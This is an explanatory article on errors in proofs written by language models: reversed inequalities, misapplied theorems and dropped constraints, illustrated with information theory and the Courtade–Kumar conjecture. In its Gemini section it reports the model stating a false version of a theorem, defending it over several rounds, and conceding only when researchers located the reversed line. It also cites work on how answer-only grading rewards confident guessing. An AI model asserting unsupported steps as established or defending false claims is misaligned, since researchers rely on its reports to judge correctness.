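# Reversed inequalities, misapplied theorems and dropped constraints in proofs written with language models

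## What counts as a hallucination in a mathematical proof?

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states without any sign of doubt. In a mathematical proof, it is a step that is false or unsupported but presented as established. Common forms include reversing an inequality, applying a real theorem where its conditions fail, and dropping one of the problem's conditions from the argument.

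Language models now write long and difficult proofs, including solutions to long-standing open problems. The question now is whether a particular proof is right, and *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes checking such proofs as a growing bottleneck.

One remedy is a proof assistant such as Lean, software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language and rejects any that does not follow. Tian and Narayanan (2026) point out in *From Formulation to Articulation* that people must still confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem as stated in ordinary language.

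### How a language model writes a proof

Mathematically, a language model is a probability distribution over texts. Many models learn this distribution by predicting each word of a large body of writing from the words before it, and further training then adjusts the result. A model writes a proof the same way it writes any other text, piece by piece, with each piece a likely continuation of the problem and the lines written so far. This procedure does not by itself test whether a line follows from the lines above it.

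Google's researchers used an advanced version of its Gemini model on a series of open problems, including a conjecture in information theory. Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* that this version explores several lines of proof in parallel and ends with a long chain of verification calls, but they warn that models can hallucinate.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute much of models' tendency to state doubtful claims confidently to grading. Suppose a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so training for high scores favours guessing. Their examples are birthdays and dissertation titles, not proofs, but the incentive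 looks much the same wherever a grader reads only the final answer, because confidently glossing over a gap in the reasoning then loses no points.

### True theorems and valid proofs

A step is a single inference from established statements to a new one. A theorem has conditions and a conclusion. For example, the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means has the condition that a and b are not negative and the conclusion that their average, (a + b)/2, is at least √(ab). If a theorem's conditions are not met, its conclusion may not hold.

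A proof is valid if every step follows from what came before, so an invalid proof can still have a true conclusion. Consider this argument that x² + 1 is greater than x for every real number x: x² is always at least x, and adding 1 to the left side makes it larger still. The conclusion is true, because x² − x + 1 equals (x − ½)² + ¾, which is never less than ¾. But the first step is false, since x² is only ¼ when x = ½. The same reasoning would also "prove" that x² + 0.1 is always greater than x, which is false at x = ½, where the left side is 0.35 and the right side is 0.5. The argument therefore gives no reason to believe either conclusion.

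Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues print a proof in which a Claude model wrote an algebraic identity with a wrong coefficient and used it to conclude that an expression is never negative. The conclusion is true for the positive numbers in question, by a standard inequality, but the proof does not establish it because the identity is false. They label a failed step and every later step as incorrect, however reasonable the later steps look in isolation.

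*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) begins with Gauss's remark that for a mathematician "half proof = 0". It uses proofs rather than numerical problems because a single flawed inference can invalidate a whole proof, whereas many popular tests grade only the final number and miss bad reasoning. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) gives evidence that models do reach correct final answers through faulty steps.

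The word "unsupported" in the definition is harder to apply than "false", because a step can be true but lack a justification. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues count such a step as an error, while ProcessBench, an older benchmark, counts it only if the gap affects the validity of the solution. Two careful graders can therefore report different error rates for the same proofs.

### Three errors in elementary algebra

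A reversed inequality is a step that asserts or uses "at most" where only "at least" holds, or the other way round. Guo and colleagues give the school-level example of concluding a − c < b − d from a < b and c < d. With 1 < 2 and 0 < 5, this gives the false statement 1 < −3. Adding two inequalities that point the same way is valid, but subtracting one reverses its direction, since c < d means −c > −d. The correct conclusion is a − d < b − c, which is the faulty line with c and d swapped.

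A misapplied theorem is a real theorem that is misquoted or used where it has not been shown to apply. The inequality of means, for example, holds for nonnegative numbers, but applying it to a = b = −1 would give −1 ≥ 1. At university level, Guo and colleagues mention differentiating a function known only to be continuous, and swapping a limit with an integral without justification. They call these "hidden assumptions" and class them as a form of hallucination because the proof relies on conditions that nobody has established. The definition also covers a theorem quoted incorrectly, such as with a condition missing.

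A dropped constraint is a condition of the problem, rather than of a theorem, that a proof stops enforcing. Suppose x and y are positive whole numbers with x + y = 5, and the task is to find the largest possible product xy. A solver reasons that the product is largest when the two numbers are equal, sets x = y = 2.5, and answers 6.25. That is correct for real numbers, but the solver has dropped the requirement that x and y be whole numbers, for which the maximum is 6, from 2 and 3. Every calculation is correct, so a reader who checks each line without returning to the problem statement may miss the error.

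One faulty step can belong to two types. A proof that states the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means backwards, as "the average of a and b is at most √(ab)", both misapplies a theorem and reverses an inequality (for 1 and 9, the average is 5 and √(ab) is 3). A dropped constraint can also cause one of the other errors. For example, x² ≥ x is true when x is at least 1 but false when x is strictly between 0 and 1, so a proof that drops a restriction to numbers in that range may use the inequality in the wrong direction.

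Published classifications allow for such overlap. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) manually sorted the errors in 583 problems that an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, had answered wrongly. They used 21 classes and placed some problems in several. They attribute many of the frequent classes to difficulty in extracting the conditions from the problem and then determining whether those conditions meet the prerequisites of the theorem the model uses.

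The names in these classifications do not line up neatly, which matters for anyone who compares their counts. The nearest equivalents are as follows.

| Error | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | Yoshida and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed inequality | Invalid inequality bound (includes bounds that lack a justification) | No separate class | Logic violation (any breach of logical or algebraic rules) |
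| Misapplied theorem | Theorem misapplication (a failure in the Lean version of the step) | Application of inappropriate theorem; misremembering theorems and formulas | Hidden assumption |
| Dropped constraint | Missing case or side condition | Ignoring conditions in the problem statement | No close match |

The entry "theorem misapplication" is the most misleading of these because, in the dataset by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, it mostly indicates a problem with the formal code. They had a model write each step in both prose and Lean, and the label means that a theorem did not fit in the Lean version. A second model reviewed 30 such steps without seeing the labels and judged 26 of them mathematically sound.

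### Invented citations and arithmetic slips

Invented citations and misapplied theorems also fit the broad definition of a hallucination, but they need different checks. An invented citation refers to a theorem that does not exist. In *MA-ProofBench* (2026), a test of formal proofs in mathematical analysis, models guessed theorem names from the naming conventions of Mathlib, Lean's library of established results. Lean reports an "unknown identifier" error when a name is fabricated. For a proof in prose, a literature search also finds invented citations, but more slowly. Neither check catches a misapplied theorem, because the theorem exists and the reference is correct. Someone has to compare the theorem's conditions with the situation where the proof applies it.

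An arithmetic slip, such as 7 × 8 = 54, can be caught by recalculating. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* counts miscalculations separately from logical gaps, and Yoshida and colleagues also put incorrect numerical calculations in a separate class. The distinction is useful because checking a proof with a calculator can remove the slips but miss a reversed inequality, since the numbers on both sides may be correct.

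### Entropy, mutual information and a noisy channel

These errors can occur in many places in information theory, the mathematics of communication over noisy links, because many of its basic results are inequalities that hold only under certain conditions. Tian and Narayanan consider the field unusually well suited to mathematics with AI, since its problems mix inequalities, probability and computations that a machine can often certify exactly.

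Its central quantity is the entropy H(X) of a random quantity X, which measures in bits how uncertain the value of X is. Entropy is the sum of p · log₂(1/p) over all possible values of X, where p is the probability of each value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits because its outcome is easier to predict.

Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. It never exceeds H(X), but a particular value of Y can increase the uncertainty. For example, if two fair coins are tossed and X records whether at least one shows heads, X is "yes" with probability ¾ and its entropy is about 0.81 bits. If the second coin, Y, shows tails, X depends only on the first coin, and the uncertainty rises to 1 bit. If Y shows heads, X must be "yes" and the uncertainty falls to zero. The average is 0.5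 bits, which is below 0.81 as the theorem requires. A proof that applied the theorem to the tails case alone would have its inequality backwards.

Mutual information is the difference between the two entropies:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Mutual information is the number of bits that Y reveals about X, which equals the number that X reveals about Y. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent.

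The standard model of noise is the binary symmetric channel. It carries a string of bits and flips each one, independently of the others, with a fixed probability called the crossover probability. MacKay (2003), in a textbook on information theory, illustrates it with a poor disk drive that gets one bit in ten wrong. Send a single fair bit X through that channel and let Y be the bit that arrives. Before the transmission, H(X) is 1 bit. Afterwards, whichever value Y takes, X agrees with it with probability 0.9 and differs with probability 0.1. Hence

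H(X|Y) = 0.1 · log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 · log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469,

I(X;Y) ≈ 1 − 0.469 = 0.531.

A bit that arrives correctly nine times in ten conveys only about 0.53 bits of information. At a crossover probability of 0.5, the output is independent of the input and the mutual information is zero. At a probability of 1, the mutual information is a full bit again, because the receiver can reverse every flip.

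The data processing inequality states that processing cannot create information. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

If we pass the received bit Y through a second channel of the same kind to get Z, then Z is wrong when exactly one of the two channels flips the bit. This has probability 0.1 · 0.9 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.18. The same calculation as before gives I(X;Z) ≈ 0.32 bits, down from 0.53.

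A proof that uses the data processing inequality must first establish that Z depends on X only through Y. If the device that produces Z also has a clean copy of X, it can output X itself, and then I(X;Z) is 1 bit, well above 0.53. The condition can also fail less visibly. Suppose Y is the bit X, flipped if a fair coin independent of X lands heads. Y alone reveals nothing about X, so I(X;Y) is zero. But Y and the coin together determine X, so if Z is computed from both, it can carry a full bit about X, and the data processing inequality for Y alone does not apply.

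## What went wrong in Gemini's work on the Courtade–Kumar conjecture?

Gemini misquoted a standard theorem, the Bonami–Beckner inequality, while trying to improve a known result about noisy bits. The theorem limits how high the peaks of a function with only low-order terms can be. Gemini applied it to functions with only high-order terms, for which it is false. When the researchers objected, Gemini defended its version and eventually gave a proof, but they found a reversed inequality in it.

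Adel Javanmard wrote the account of this work in the paper by Woodruff and colleagues. Javanmard gives short excerpts from the sessions rather than full transcripts, so readers can see the error but not how many rounds it took to find.

### One bit about a noisy string

Suppose X is a string of n fair bits, and Y is the same string after a binary symmetric channel has flipped each bit with probability α. A rule b turns X into a single bit, b(X). The problem is to find the rule that maximizes the mutual information between b(X) and Y.

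The simplest rule copies one chosen bit of X and ignores the others. Mathematicians call it a dictator. Its mutual information with Y is 1 − H(α), where H(α) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability α. At α = 0.1 this is the 0.531 bits found above. Courtade and Kumar conjectured, in a 2013 conference paper and a 2014 article, that no rule does better:

I(b(X);Y) ≤ 1 − H(α)

for every rule, every n and every α.

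When α = 0.1, a majority vote among three bits conveys only 0.457 bits, even though all three received bits carry some information about the result. If the three received bits agree, which happens a quarter of the time, the majority in X matches them with probability 0.972. Otherwise it matches the majority in Y with probability 0.828. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore about 0.543 bits. The exclusive-or of two bits, which records whether they differ, conveys even less, 0.32 bits. Noise changes it when exactly one of the two bits flips, so it conveys the same amount as a single bit sent through two channels in a row.

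According to *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* (Chen, Gohari and colleagues, 2026), Courtade and Kumar checked the conjecture numerically for strings of up to seven bits, but a proof has to cover every length.

### What Gemini proved about unbalanced rules

Courtade and Kumar did prove a weaker inequality, in which the information from each received bit is counted separately:

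I(b(X);Y₁) + … + I(b(X);Yₙ) ≤ 1 − H(α).

The sum can miss information that the received bits carry only jointly. For the exclusive-or of two bits, neither received bit alone carries any information about the output, so the sum is zero, but the pair carries 0.32 bits. Their proof also covered only balanced rules, which output each value for exactly half of all strings. They asked whether the inequality also holds for unbalanced rules, and expected this question to be considerably easier than the main conjecture.

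The researchers gave Gemini the Courtade–Kumar paper and asked it to prove the conjecture or make progress on it. The model replied that the conjecture remained open, and then answered the question about unbalanced rules. Its proof codes bits as 1 and −1 and uses two kinds of quantity: the average output μ, and for each coordinate i the average zᵢ of the output times xᵢ. It has four steps:

1. Sorting the outputs along each coordinate makes the rule monotone, so that changing an input from −1 to 1 never lowers the output. Sorting keeps μ fixed and never reduces the sum.
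2. For a monotone rule, each zᵢ lies between 0 and 1 − |μ|, and the squares of the zᵢ add up to at most 1 − μ².
3. The sum of informations is a convex function of those squares, so it is largest at a corner of the allowed region. This bounds it by K times the information from one coordinate with the largest allowed zᵢ, where K = (1 + |μ|)/(1 − |μ|).
4. That bound and the dictator's information are both zero when the output is pure noise. As the noise decreases, the dictator's information grows at least as fast.

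For example, the rule "both of the first two bits are 1" is unbalanced, with μ = −½ and K = 3. At α = 0.1, each of the two bits contributes 0.172 bits, for a total of 0.343. The bound from step 3 is three times 0.172, or 0.515, which is still below 0.531.

This part of the work held up, but many of the model's intermediate steps were so cryptic that the researchers had to ask repeatedly for clarification. They assembled and checked the final proof themselves. Javanmard and Woodruff published it in January 2026 in *Progress on the Courtade-Kumar Conjecture*.

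### Samorodnitsky's result for high noise

The error came in the next task, which concerned very noisy channels. At α = ½ the output is independent of the input, so the relevant measure is how far α is from ½. The papers measure this with λ = (1 − 2α)², which is 0.64 at α = 0.1 and 0.01 at α = 0.45.

Samorodnitsky (2015), in *On the entropy of a noisy function*, developed a method that settles the conjecture for small enough λ. A follow-up note, *The "Most informative boolean function" conjecture holds for high noise* (2015), supplied the details for unbalanced rules. The theorem shows that, for some δ > 0, the conjecture holds whenever λ ≤ δ, but it gives no value for δ.

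The argument starts from a rule at least as informative as a dictator. At high noise, almost all of this rule's variation must come from single coordinates rather than combinations of them. A theorem by Friedgut, Kalai and Naor then implies that the rule agrees with a dictator on nearly all strings. Samorodnitsky shows that such a rule cannot be more informative than a dictator.

When the researchers gave Gemini the first of these papers and asked for further progress, it only summarised the method. They kept prompting it to refine the result, and after several rounds of checking its own logic, it claimed to have raised the threshold δ. The draft was well organised and cited the right literature, and the researchers found the mistake only when they reviewed it by hand.

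### Fourier levels and norms

The mistake concerns functions on strings of 1s and −1s. Every such function is a sum of products of coordinates, with a coefficient in front of each product. This sum is its Fourier expansion. For the majority of three bits it is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The level of a term is the number of coordinates it multiplies, so majority has terms on levels 1 and 3. The weight on a level is the sum of the squared coefficients of its terms, which for majority is ¾ on level 1 and ¼ on level 3. A dictator has all its weight on level 1. The weights of any function h add up to the average of h², written E[h²].

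Levels are useful because noise only rescales them. Averaging a function over noisy copies of its input multiplies each term on level k by ρᵏ, where ρ = 1 − 2α, so terms on higher levels shrink more. At α = 0.1, level 1 terms are multiplied by 0.8 and level 3 terms by 0.512.

A norm measures the size of a function. For q ≥ 1,

‖h‖_q = (E[|h|^q])^(1/q).

A larger q gives more weight to rare, large values. If a function equals 10 on one string in a hundred and 0 elsewhere, its 2-norm is 1 but its 4-norm is about 3.16. If a function takes only the values 1 and −1, both norms are 1. So the ratio of the 4-norm to the 2-norm measures how spiky a function is.

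### The misquoted theorem

The Bonami–Beckner inequality describes how noise flattens spikes. It is the basic example of hypercontractivity, a family of inequalities that bound a higher norm by a lower one. Write T_ρ f for the function f after averaging over noise. In the case needed here, the inequality states that

‖T_ρ f‖_q ≤ ‖f‖₂ when q ≥ 2 and 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 1/√(q − 1).

A well-known consequence concerns functions without any noise. If h has terms only on levels up to k, then

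‖h‖_q ≤ (√(q − 1))ᵏ ‖h‖₂.

The literature always restricts this result to low levels, for instance in *Optimal certification of constant-local Hamiltonians* (2025) and *Hypercontractive inequalities via SOS, and the Frankl–Rödl graph* (2012). Gemini stated the same formula for functions with terms only on levels k and above.

The researchers noticed the discrepancy when they tried to verify the claim, and asked Gemini to resolve it. Gemini first defended its statement, then produced a proof after several more rounds of questions. The researchers traced the problem to one line of the proof, where an inequality had been reversed, and Gemini conceded the error only after they identified that line. The episode contains two of the errors defined earlier. Gemini misapplied a theorem by quoting a false version of a real result, and the proof it offered in support contained a reversed inequality.

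Woodruff and colleagues do not reproduce the faulty line, but the usual derivation has an obvious place for such a flip. Let g be the function obtained from h by multiplying each term on level j by (√(q − 1))ʲ. Noise with ρ = 1/√(q − 1) exactly undoes this multiplication, so T_ρ g = h, and the Bonami–Beckner inequality gives ‖h‖_q ≤ ‖g‖₂. It remains to compare g with h. If W_j is the weight of h on level j, then

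‖g‖₂² = the sum over j of (q − 1)ʲ W_j.

When h has no terms above level k, every factor (q − 1)ʲ is at most (q − 1)ᵏ, so the sum is at most (q − 1)ᵏ ‖h‖₂², which gives the theorem. *Between Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite* (2012) uses the same step in a more general setting. When h has no terms below level k, every factor is at least (q − 1)ᵏ, so the sum is at least (q − 1)ᵏ ‖h‖₂². This gives a lower bound on ‖g‖₂, from which no upper bound on ‖h‖_q follows. Writing "at most" instead of "at least" in this step gives exactly Gemini's claim.

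The false version also resembles a true statement. For a function on levels k and above, noise multiplies the 2-norm by at most ρᵏ, because higher levels shrink more. The bound on the q-norm does not hold under the same condition. A model or a person could easily confuse the two inequalities, although nothing in the account shows that this happened.

### A counterexample on sixteen strings

A small example is enough to refute the claim. Take the 16 strings of four signs, and let h equal 15 on the string (1, 1, 1, 1) and −1 on the other fifteen. The average of h is (15 − 15)/16 = 0. A function's average is its level-0 term, so h has terms only on levels 1 and above, and Gemini's claim applies with k = 1. For q = 4 it predicts

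‖h‖₄ ≤ √3 ‖h‖₂.

The two averages needed are

E[h²] = (15² + 15 · 1)/16 = 240/16 = 15,

E[h⁴] = (15⁴ + 15 · 1)/16 = 50,640/16 = 3165.

So ‖h‖₂ = √15 ≈ 3.87 and ‖h‖₄ = 3165^(1/4) ≈ 7.50. The ratio ‖h‖₄/‖h‖₂ is about 1.94, but it would be at most √3 ≈ 1.73 if the claim were true.

This example does not contradict the true theorem. The Fourier expansion of h is the sum of all fifteen products of one or more coordinates, each with coefficient 1, so it reaches level 4. With k = 4, the theorem allows a ratio of up to (√3)⁴ = 9.

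The claim would still be false with a larger constant. On strings of n signs, let h equal 2ⁿ − 1 on one string and −1 on the rest. The ratio is about 1.57 for n = 3, which is within the limit, but about 5.65 for n = 10, and it grows without bound as n increases. For any larger k, removing the terms below level k from h gives a counterexample when n is large enough.

An even quicker reason for suspicion comes from setting k = 1. The claim then covers every function whose average is zero, and such functions can have arbitrarily tall spikes. A few lines of arithmetic would have settled the dispute without finding the faulty line. Woodruff and colleagues recommend asking models to search for counterexamples to conjectures, but the account of this dispute mentions no such search.

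### The repair, one level at a time

The final proof shows why the false version was convenient. Samorodnitsky's method splits a noisy function into an even part and an odd part, and the proof needs a bound on the 4-norm of the odd part, Z. Z has terms on levels 1, 3, 5 and so on, possibly up to n. Applying the correct theorem to all of Z at once would give a factor of up to (√3)ⁿ, which is useless for long strings. The false version would give a factor of only (√3)³ ≈ 5.2 for the terms on levels 3 and above, whatever the string's length.

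The repaired proof applies the theorem to each level separately. A function with terms only on level k certainly has none above level k, so the theorem holds for it with the factor (√3)ᵏ. Noise has meanwhile multiplied that level by λ^(k/2). If M is an upper bound on the original function, the level-k part Z_k therefore satisfies

‖Z_k‖₄ ≤ M (√(3λ))ᵏ.

The Minkowski inequality, which states that the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, then combines the levels. When λ is below ⅓, the bounds for levels 3, 5, 7 and so on form a geometric series with a finite total:

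M (3λ)^(3/2) / (1 − 3λ).

At λ = 0.01 this is about 0.0054 M. The noise shrinks the high levels faster than the factors (√3)ᵏ enlarge them, so the proof works without the false inequality.

The payoff is a sharper estimate of how much information any rule can preserve at high noise. The main term of this estimate is proportional to λ. In Samorodnitsky's version the error is O(λ^(4/3)), meaning at most some constant times λ^(4/3) when λ is small. The new proof lowers it to O(λ²). No general bound of this kind can have an error of smaller order, because the dictator's own information contains a λ² term:

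1 − H(α) = λ/(2 ln 2) + λ²/(12 ln 2) + ….

The better estimate also shows that any rule at least as informative as a dictator has weight O(λ) on levels 2 and above, improving the earlier bound of O(λ^(1/3)). For the longer paper by Javanmard and Woodruff, the researchers defined the lemmas, had the model draft the proofs, and then verified and refined the drafts.

### Does the new proof cover more noise levels?

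The repaired work still contains a doubtful step. Both papers state that the conjecture holds whenever λ is at most some constant δ_opt, and that δ_opt is strictly larger than the threshold from the earlier analysis. Their reason is that a condition involving λ is easier to satisfy than a similar one involving λ^(1/3), because λ approaches zero faster. But the comparison depends on constants that the O-notation omits.

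A simplified version, without the logarithms in the actual conditions, makes the difficulty plain. Suppose the old analysis bounds the weight on high levels by A λ^(1/3) and the new one by B λ. Suppose too that the last part of the proof works once this weight is at most c. The conjecture then follows from the old analysis for

λ ≤ (c/A)³

and from the new analysis for

λ ≤ c/B.

If c = 0.1 and A = 1, the old threshold is 0.001. The new threshold is a hundred times larger (0.1) when B = 1, but ten times smaller (0.0001) when B = 1000. It is larger than the old one only if B is less than A³/c², and neither paper computes any of these numbers.

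Whatever the constants A and B, Bλ is smaller than Aλ^(1/3) once λ is small enough. But a threshold is a particular positive number, and whether Bλ is smaller there depends on the constants. Samorodnitsky's theorem about near-dictators also requires λ to be below an unspecified constant. If that requirement determined the old threshold, a better bound on the high levels would not raise it.

So "strictly larger" does not follow from the argument given. It may still be true, and tracking the constants through both proofs could settle the question. Under the definition used here, the comparison is an unsupported step presented as established, although the papers do not record whether a person or the model first wrote it. The O(λ²) estimate does not depend on the comparison. When Chen and colleagues, including Javanmard and Woodruff, later summarised the January paper, they credited it with the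 optimal error term and did not mention a wider range.

Explicit thresholds are possible in this subject. Vu and Tran (2026) report in *Dictators are most informative* that Yu proved the conjecture for balanced rules for every ρ up to 0.914, which covers every crossover probability from 0.043 to ½.

### The proofs of September 2026

The thresholds soon lost most of their importance, because several groups proved the conjecture for all noise levels and all rules. Kramer and Saglam (2026), in *On the most informative Boolean function under noise*, had a first proof by September 17 and a simpler one by September 20. Three other groups submitted proofs on September 21 and 22, and OpenAI released two more in October, both dated September 24. The full theorem also implies the inequality Gemini had proved for unbalanced rules. Because the received bits are independent, the information they each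 carry about the rule's output cannot add up to more than the information they carry jointly.

Low noise had been a major obstacle. With no noise, every balanced rule conveys exactly one bit, so the dictator's advantage disappears as α approaches zero. At α = 0.001, for example, a dictator conveys about 0.989 bits and the exclusive-or of two bits about 0.979, even though the exclusive-or agrees with any given dictator on only half of all strings. A proof has to show that a dictator conveys at least as much as rules very different from it, even as the difference shrinks to zero.

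Mahdavifar and Beirami (2026), in *The Most Informative Bit and Beyond*, deal with this by tracking how a gap changes with the noise. The gap is the information from a given rule minus the information from a dictator, and they prove that a positive gap must grow as the noise decreases. A gap that is positive at any noise level would therefore be positive at zero noise. But at zero noise the dictator conveys one bit of information, the most a single bit can carry, so the gap there cannot be positive. Vu and Tran use a similar contradiction near zero noise. Elsewhere they treat rules close to a single coordinate separately from rules that depend on many, and cover the full range of noise in six intervals.

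Chen and colleagues also vary the noise, but they reduce the problem to an inequality that does not involve n. As the noise increases, the uncertainty about b(X) grows at a rate given by a sum over pairs of strings that differ in one bit. They split the strings into two halves by the value of one coordinate and use induction on n, which works if an inequality holds for four numbers: the average probability and the average entropy in each half. They prove this inequality by analysis near the boundaries of the domain and by interval arithmetic elsewhere, which computes guaranteed ranges instead of rounded values. Some of the Google researchers on the paper had also worked on the earlier Gemini sessions, and Chen and colleagues attribute the overwhelming majority of the paper's new ideas to AI.

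Kramer and Saglam found a much shorter route by proving something stronger. Let m be the probability that the rule outputs "yes" and H(b) the entropy of its output. They show that the mutual information is at most

Q = (1 − 2α)² H(b) − [(1 − 2α)² − (1 − H(α))] · 4m(1 − m),

and that Q is at most 1 − H(α). For a balanced rule, H(b) and 4m(1 − m) both equal 1, and Q reduces to the dictator's information. For the unbalanced rule "both bits are 1" at α = 0.1, the information is about 0.40 bits, Q is about 0.44 and the dictator's value is 0.53. Because Q takes account of bias, it suits an induction in which fixing one bit can turn a balanced rule into an unbalanced one. The strengthening has to be chosen with care. Courtade and Kumar had proposed the bound (1 − H(α)) H(b), which later work showed to be too strong in general.

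The conjecture does not generalise to all longer summaries. Copying k coordinates preserves k(1 − H(α)) bits of information, but for some k, other rules that output k bits preserve more. Chandar and Tchamkerten had already found counterexamples for k ≥ 11. Mahdavifar and Beirami construct better rules from error-correcting codes for every k ≥ 8, and conjecture that copying coordinates remains optimal for k from 2 to 7.

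## How does an inequality end up pointing the wrong way?

Most reversals happen at a step that turns a bound on one quantity into a bound on another. Subtraction, negation, averaging and conditioning can all change the direction of an inequality, some only in certain cases. Gemini's flipped hypercontractive bound may have arisen this way.

### Subtraction and Fano's inequality

An upper bound on a subtracted quantity gives a lower bound on the difference. If T is at most 3, then 10 − T is at least 7. Mutual information is also a difference, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), so an upper bound on the remaining uncertainty H(X|Y) gives a lower bound on I(X;Y).

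Fano's inequality is the standard bound of this kind. Suppose X is one of M messages, and a receiver who sees Y guesses X wrongly with probability p. Then

H(X|Y) ≤ H(p) + p · log₂(M − 1),

where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The first term covers the uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong. If it is wrong, X is one of the other M − 1 messages, and at most log₂(M − 1) bits settle which. That happens only with probability p.

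For four equally likely messages, H(X) is 2 bits. If p = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.469 + 0.1 · 1.585 ≈ 0.63, so

H(X|Y) ≤ 0.63,

I(X;Y) ≥ 2 − 0.63 = 1.37.

Both bounds hold whenever the error is at most 0.1, because the right-hand side of Fano's inequality increases with p until p reaches ¾.

A proof that states this as I(X;Y) ≤ 1.37 has reversed the inequality. A noiseless channel has zero error, which is within the 0.1 limit, and conveys 2 bits. The reversed inequality can fail even when the error is exactly 0.1. Suppose a channel delivers the right message nine times in ten and otherwise delivers the next message in a fixed circular order. The receiver's best guess is wrong 10 percent of the time, but each output leaves only two possible messages, so H(X|Y) is 0.469 bits and I(X;Y) is 1.53 bits. The information falls to 1.37 bits only when the errors spread evenly over the other three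 messages.

The mistake is easy to make because Fano's inequality usually appears in impossibility proofs. Suppose the channel can convey at most 1 bit, so I(X;Y) ≤ 1 and therefore H(X|Y) ≥ 1. Fano's inequality then gives H(p) + p · log₂ 3 ≥ 1, so p ≥ 0.189. The upper bound on the information comes from the channel, and Fano's inequality converts it into a lower bound on the error.

### Upper and lower bounds on a maximum

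The capacity of a channel is the largest mutual information that any input distribution can achieve, so a calculation with one distribution gives only a lower bound. For example, if the input to a binary symmetric channel with crossover probability 0.1 is 1 with probability 0.9, the output is 1 with probability 0.82 and has an entropy of 0.680 bits. Subtracting the noise entropy of 0.469 bits gives a mutual information of 0.211 bits, so the capacity is at least 0.211 bits. An upper bound needs an argument that covers every input distribution. The output of this channel is a single bit, so its entropy is at most 1 bit and the mutual information is at most 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Fair input bits achieve that value, so it is the capacity.

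The same distinction matters for games in which two players answer a referee's questions without communicating. A game's value is the best probability of winning. In the repeated game, the referee plays n independent copies at once, and the players win only if they win every copy. If they play each copy separately, using the best strategy for a single game, they win with probability equal to the value to the power n, so the repeated game's value is at least that large. It can be larger, because a player may use all n questions they receive to choose each answer.

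In one game, Alice and Bob each receive a random bit. They win if they name the same player and both state that player's bit correctly. The best strategy wins half the time, since one player has to guess the other's bit. If they play two copies at once, both can name Alice in copy 1 and Bob in copy 2. Alice states her copy-1 bit both times, and Bob states his copy-2 bit both times. They win both copies if those two bits are equal and lose both otherwise. They therefore win both copies with probability ½, whereas playing the copies separately would give only ¼.

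Parallel repetition theorems supply the missing upper bound. OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, released in August 2026, includes one for players who share an entangled quantum state. For any finite game with value below 1, the value of the repeated game decreases exponentially with n. According to the proof, the separate-play formula is "not an upper bound on unrestricted joint strategies".

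### Jensen's inequality

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never lies below the graph, and concave if the line never lies above it. For a convex function f, Jensen's inequality states that

f(average of X) ≤ average of f(X),

and for a concave function the inequality points the other way. The square is convex. For the numbers 1 and 3, the square of the average is 4 and the average of the squares is 5. The square root is concave. For 1 and 9, the root of the average is about 2.24 and the average of the roots is 2. A proof that cites Jensen's inequality without saying which kind of function it has leaves the direction unsupported.

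Inequalities involving mutual information are easy to reverse because it is concave in one argument and convex in the other. It is concave in the input distribution when the channel is fixed. An input that is always 0 or always 1 conveys nothing, but an even mixture of the two conveys 1 bit through a noiseless channel. Mutual information is convex in the channel when the input distribution is fixed. A channel that flips no bits and one that flips every bit each convey 1 bit about a fair input, but if a hidden coin toss chooses between them for each bit, the receiver learns nothing.

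Jensen's inequality also gives the kind of upper bound that Fano's cannot. Let m(y) be the probability of the likeliest message once the receiver has seen y. No message has a higher probability, so the remaining entropy is at least log₂(1/m(y)). This is a convex function of m(y), and the average of m(y) is the probability that the best guess is right. If the best guess is wrong with probability p, Jensen's inequality gives

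H(X|Y) ≥ log₂(1/(1 − p)).

For four equally likely messages and p = 0.1, H(X|Y) is at least 0.152 and I(X;Y) is at most 1.85. Fano's inequality bounds these quantities in the opposite direction and applies to any guess with a small error probability, whereas these bounds require that no guess has an error probability below p.

OpenAI's repetition proof uses a concave function correctly, but at a price. Let d be the distance between the two players' descriptions of a quantum state. The proof has a bound on the average of d² and needs one on the average of d^(1/6). Since d^(1/6) is (d²)^(1/12), and the twelfth root is concave,

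average of d^(1/6) ≤ (average of d²)^(1/12).

If d is always 0.01, both sides equal 0.68. If d is 1 in one case out of a hundred and 0 otherwise, the right-hand side is still 0.68, but the left-hand side is only 0.01. So a bound in the right direction can be very weak. The twelfth root helps explain why the theorem's rate of decay contains ε¹³, where ε is the gap between the game's value and 1. *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three* (2026) avoids this loss in the averaging step and, with other improvements, replaces ε¹³ with ε³.

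### Conditioning can raise or lower mutual information

Conditioning never raises entropy on average, but no such rule holds for mutual information. The conditional version is

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z),

the average number of bits that Y reveals about X to someone who already knows Z. Knowing Z can reduce both terms, so the effect on the difference depends on which falls further.

Let X and Y be independent fair bits and let Z = X⊕Y, their exclusive-or. Since X and Y are independent, I(X;Y) = 0. X is also independent of Z alone, so H(X|Z) = 1, but Y and Z together determine X, so H(X|Y,Z) = 0. Conditioning on Z therefore raises the mutual information from 0 to I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z) = 1 bit.

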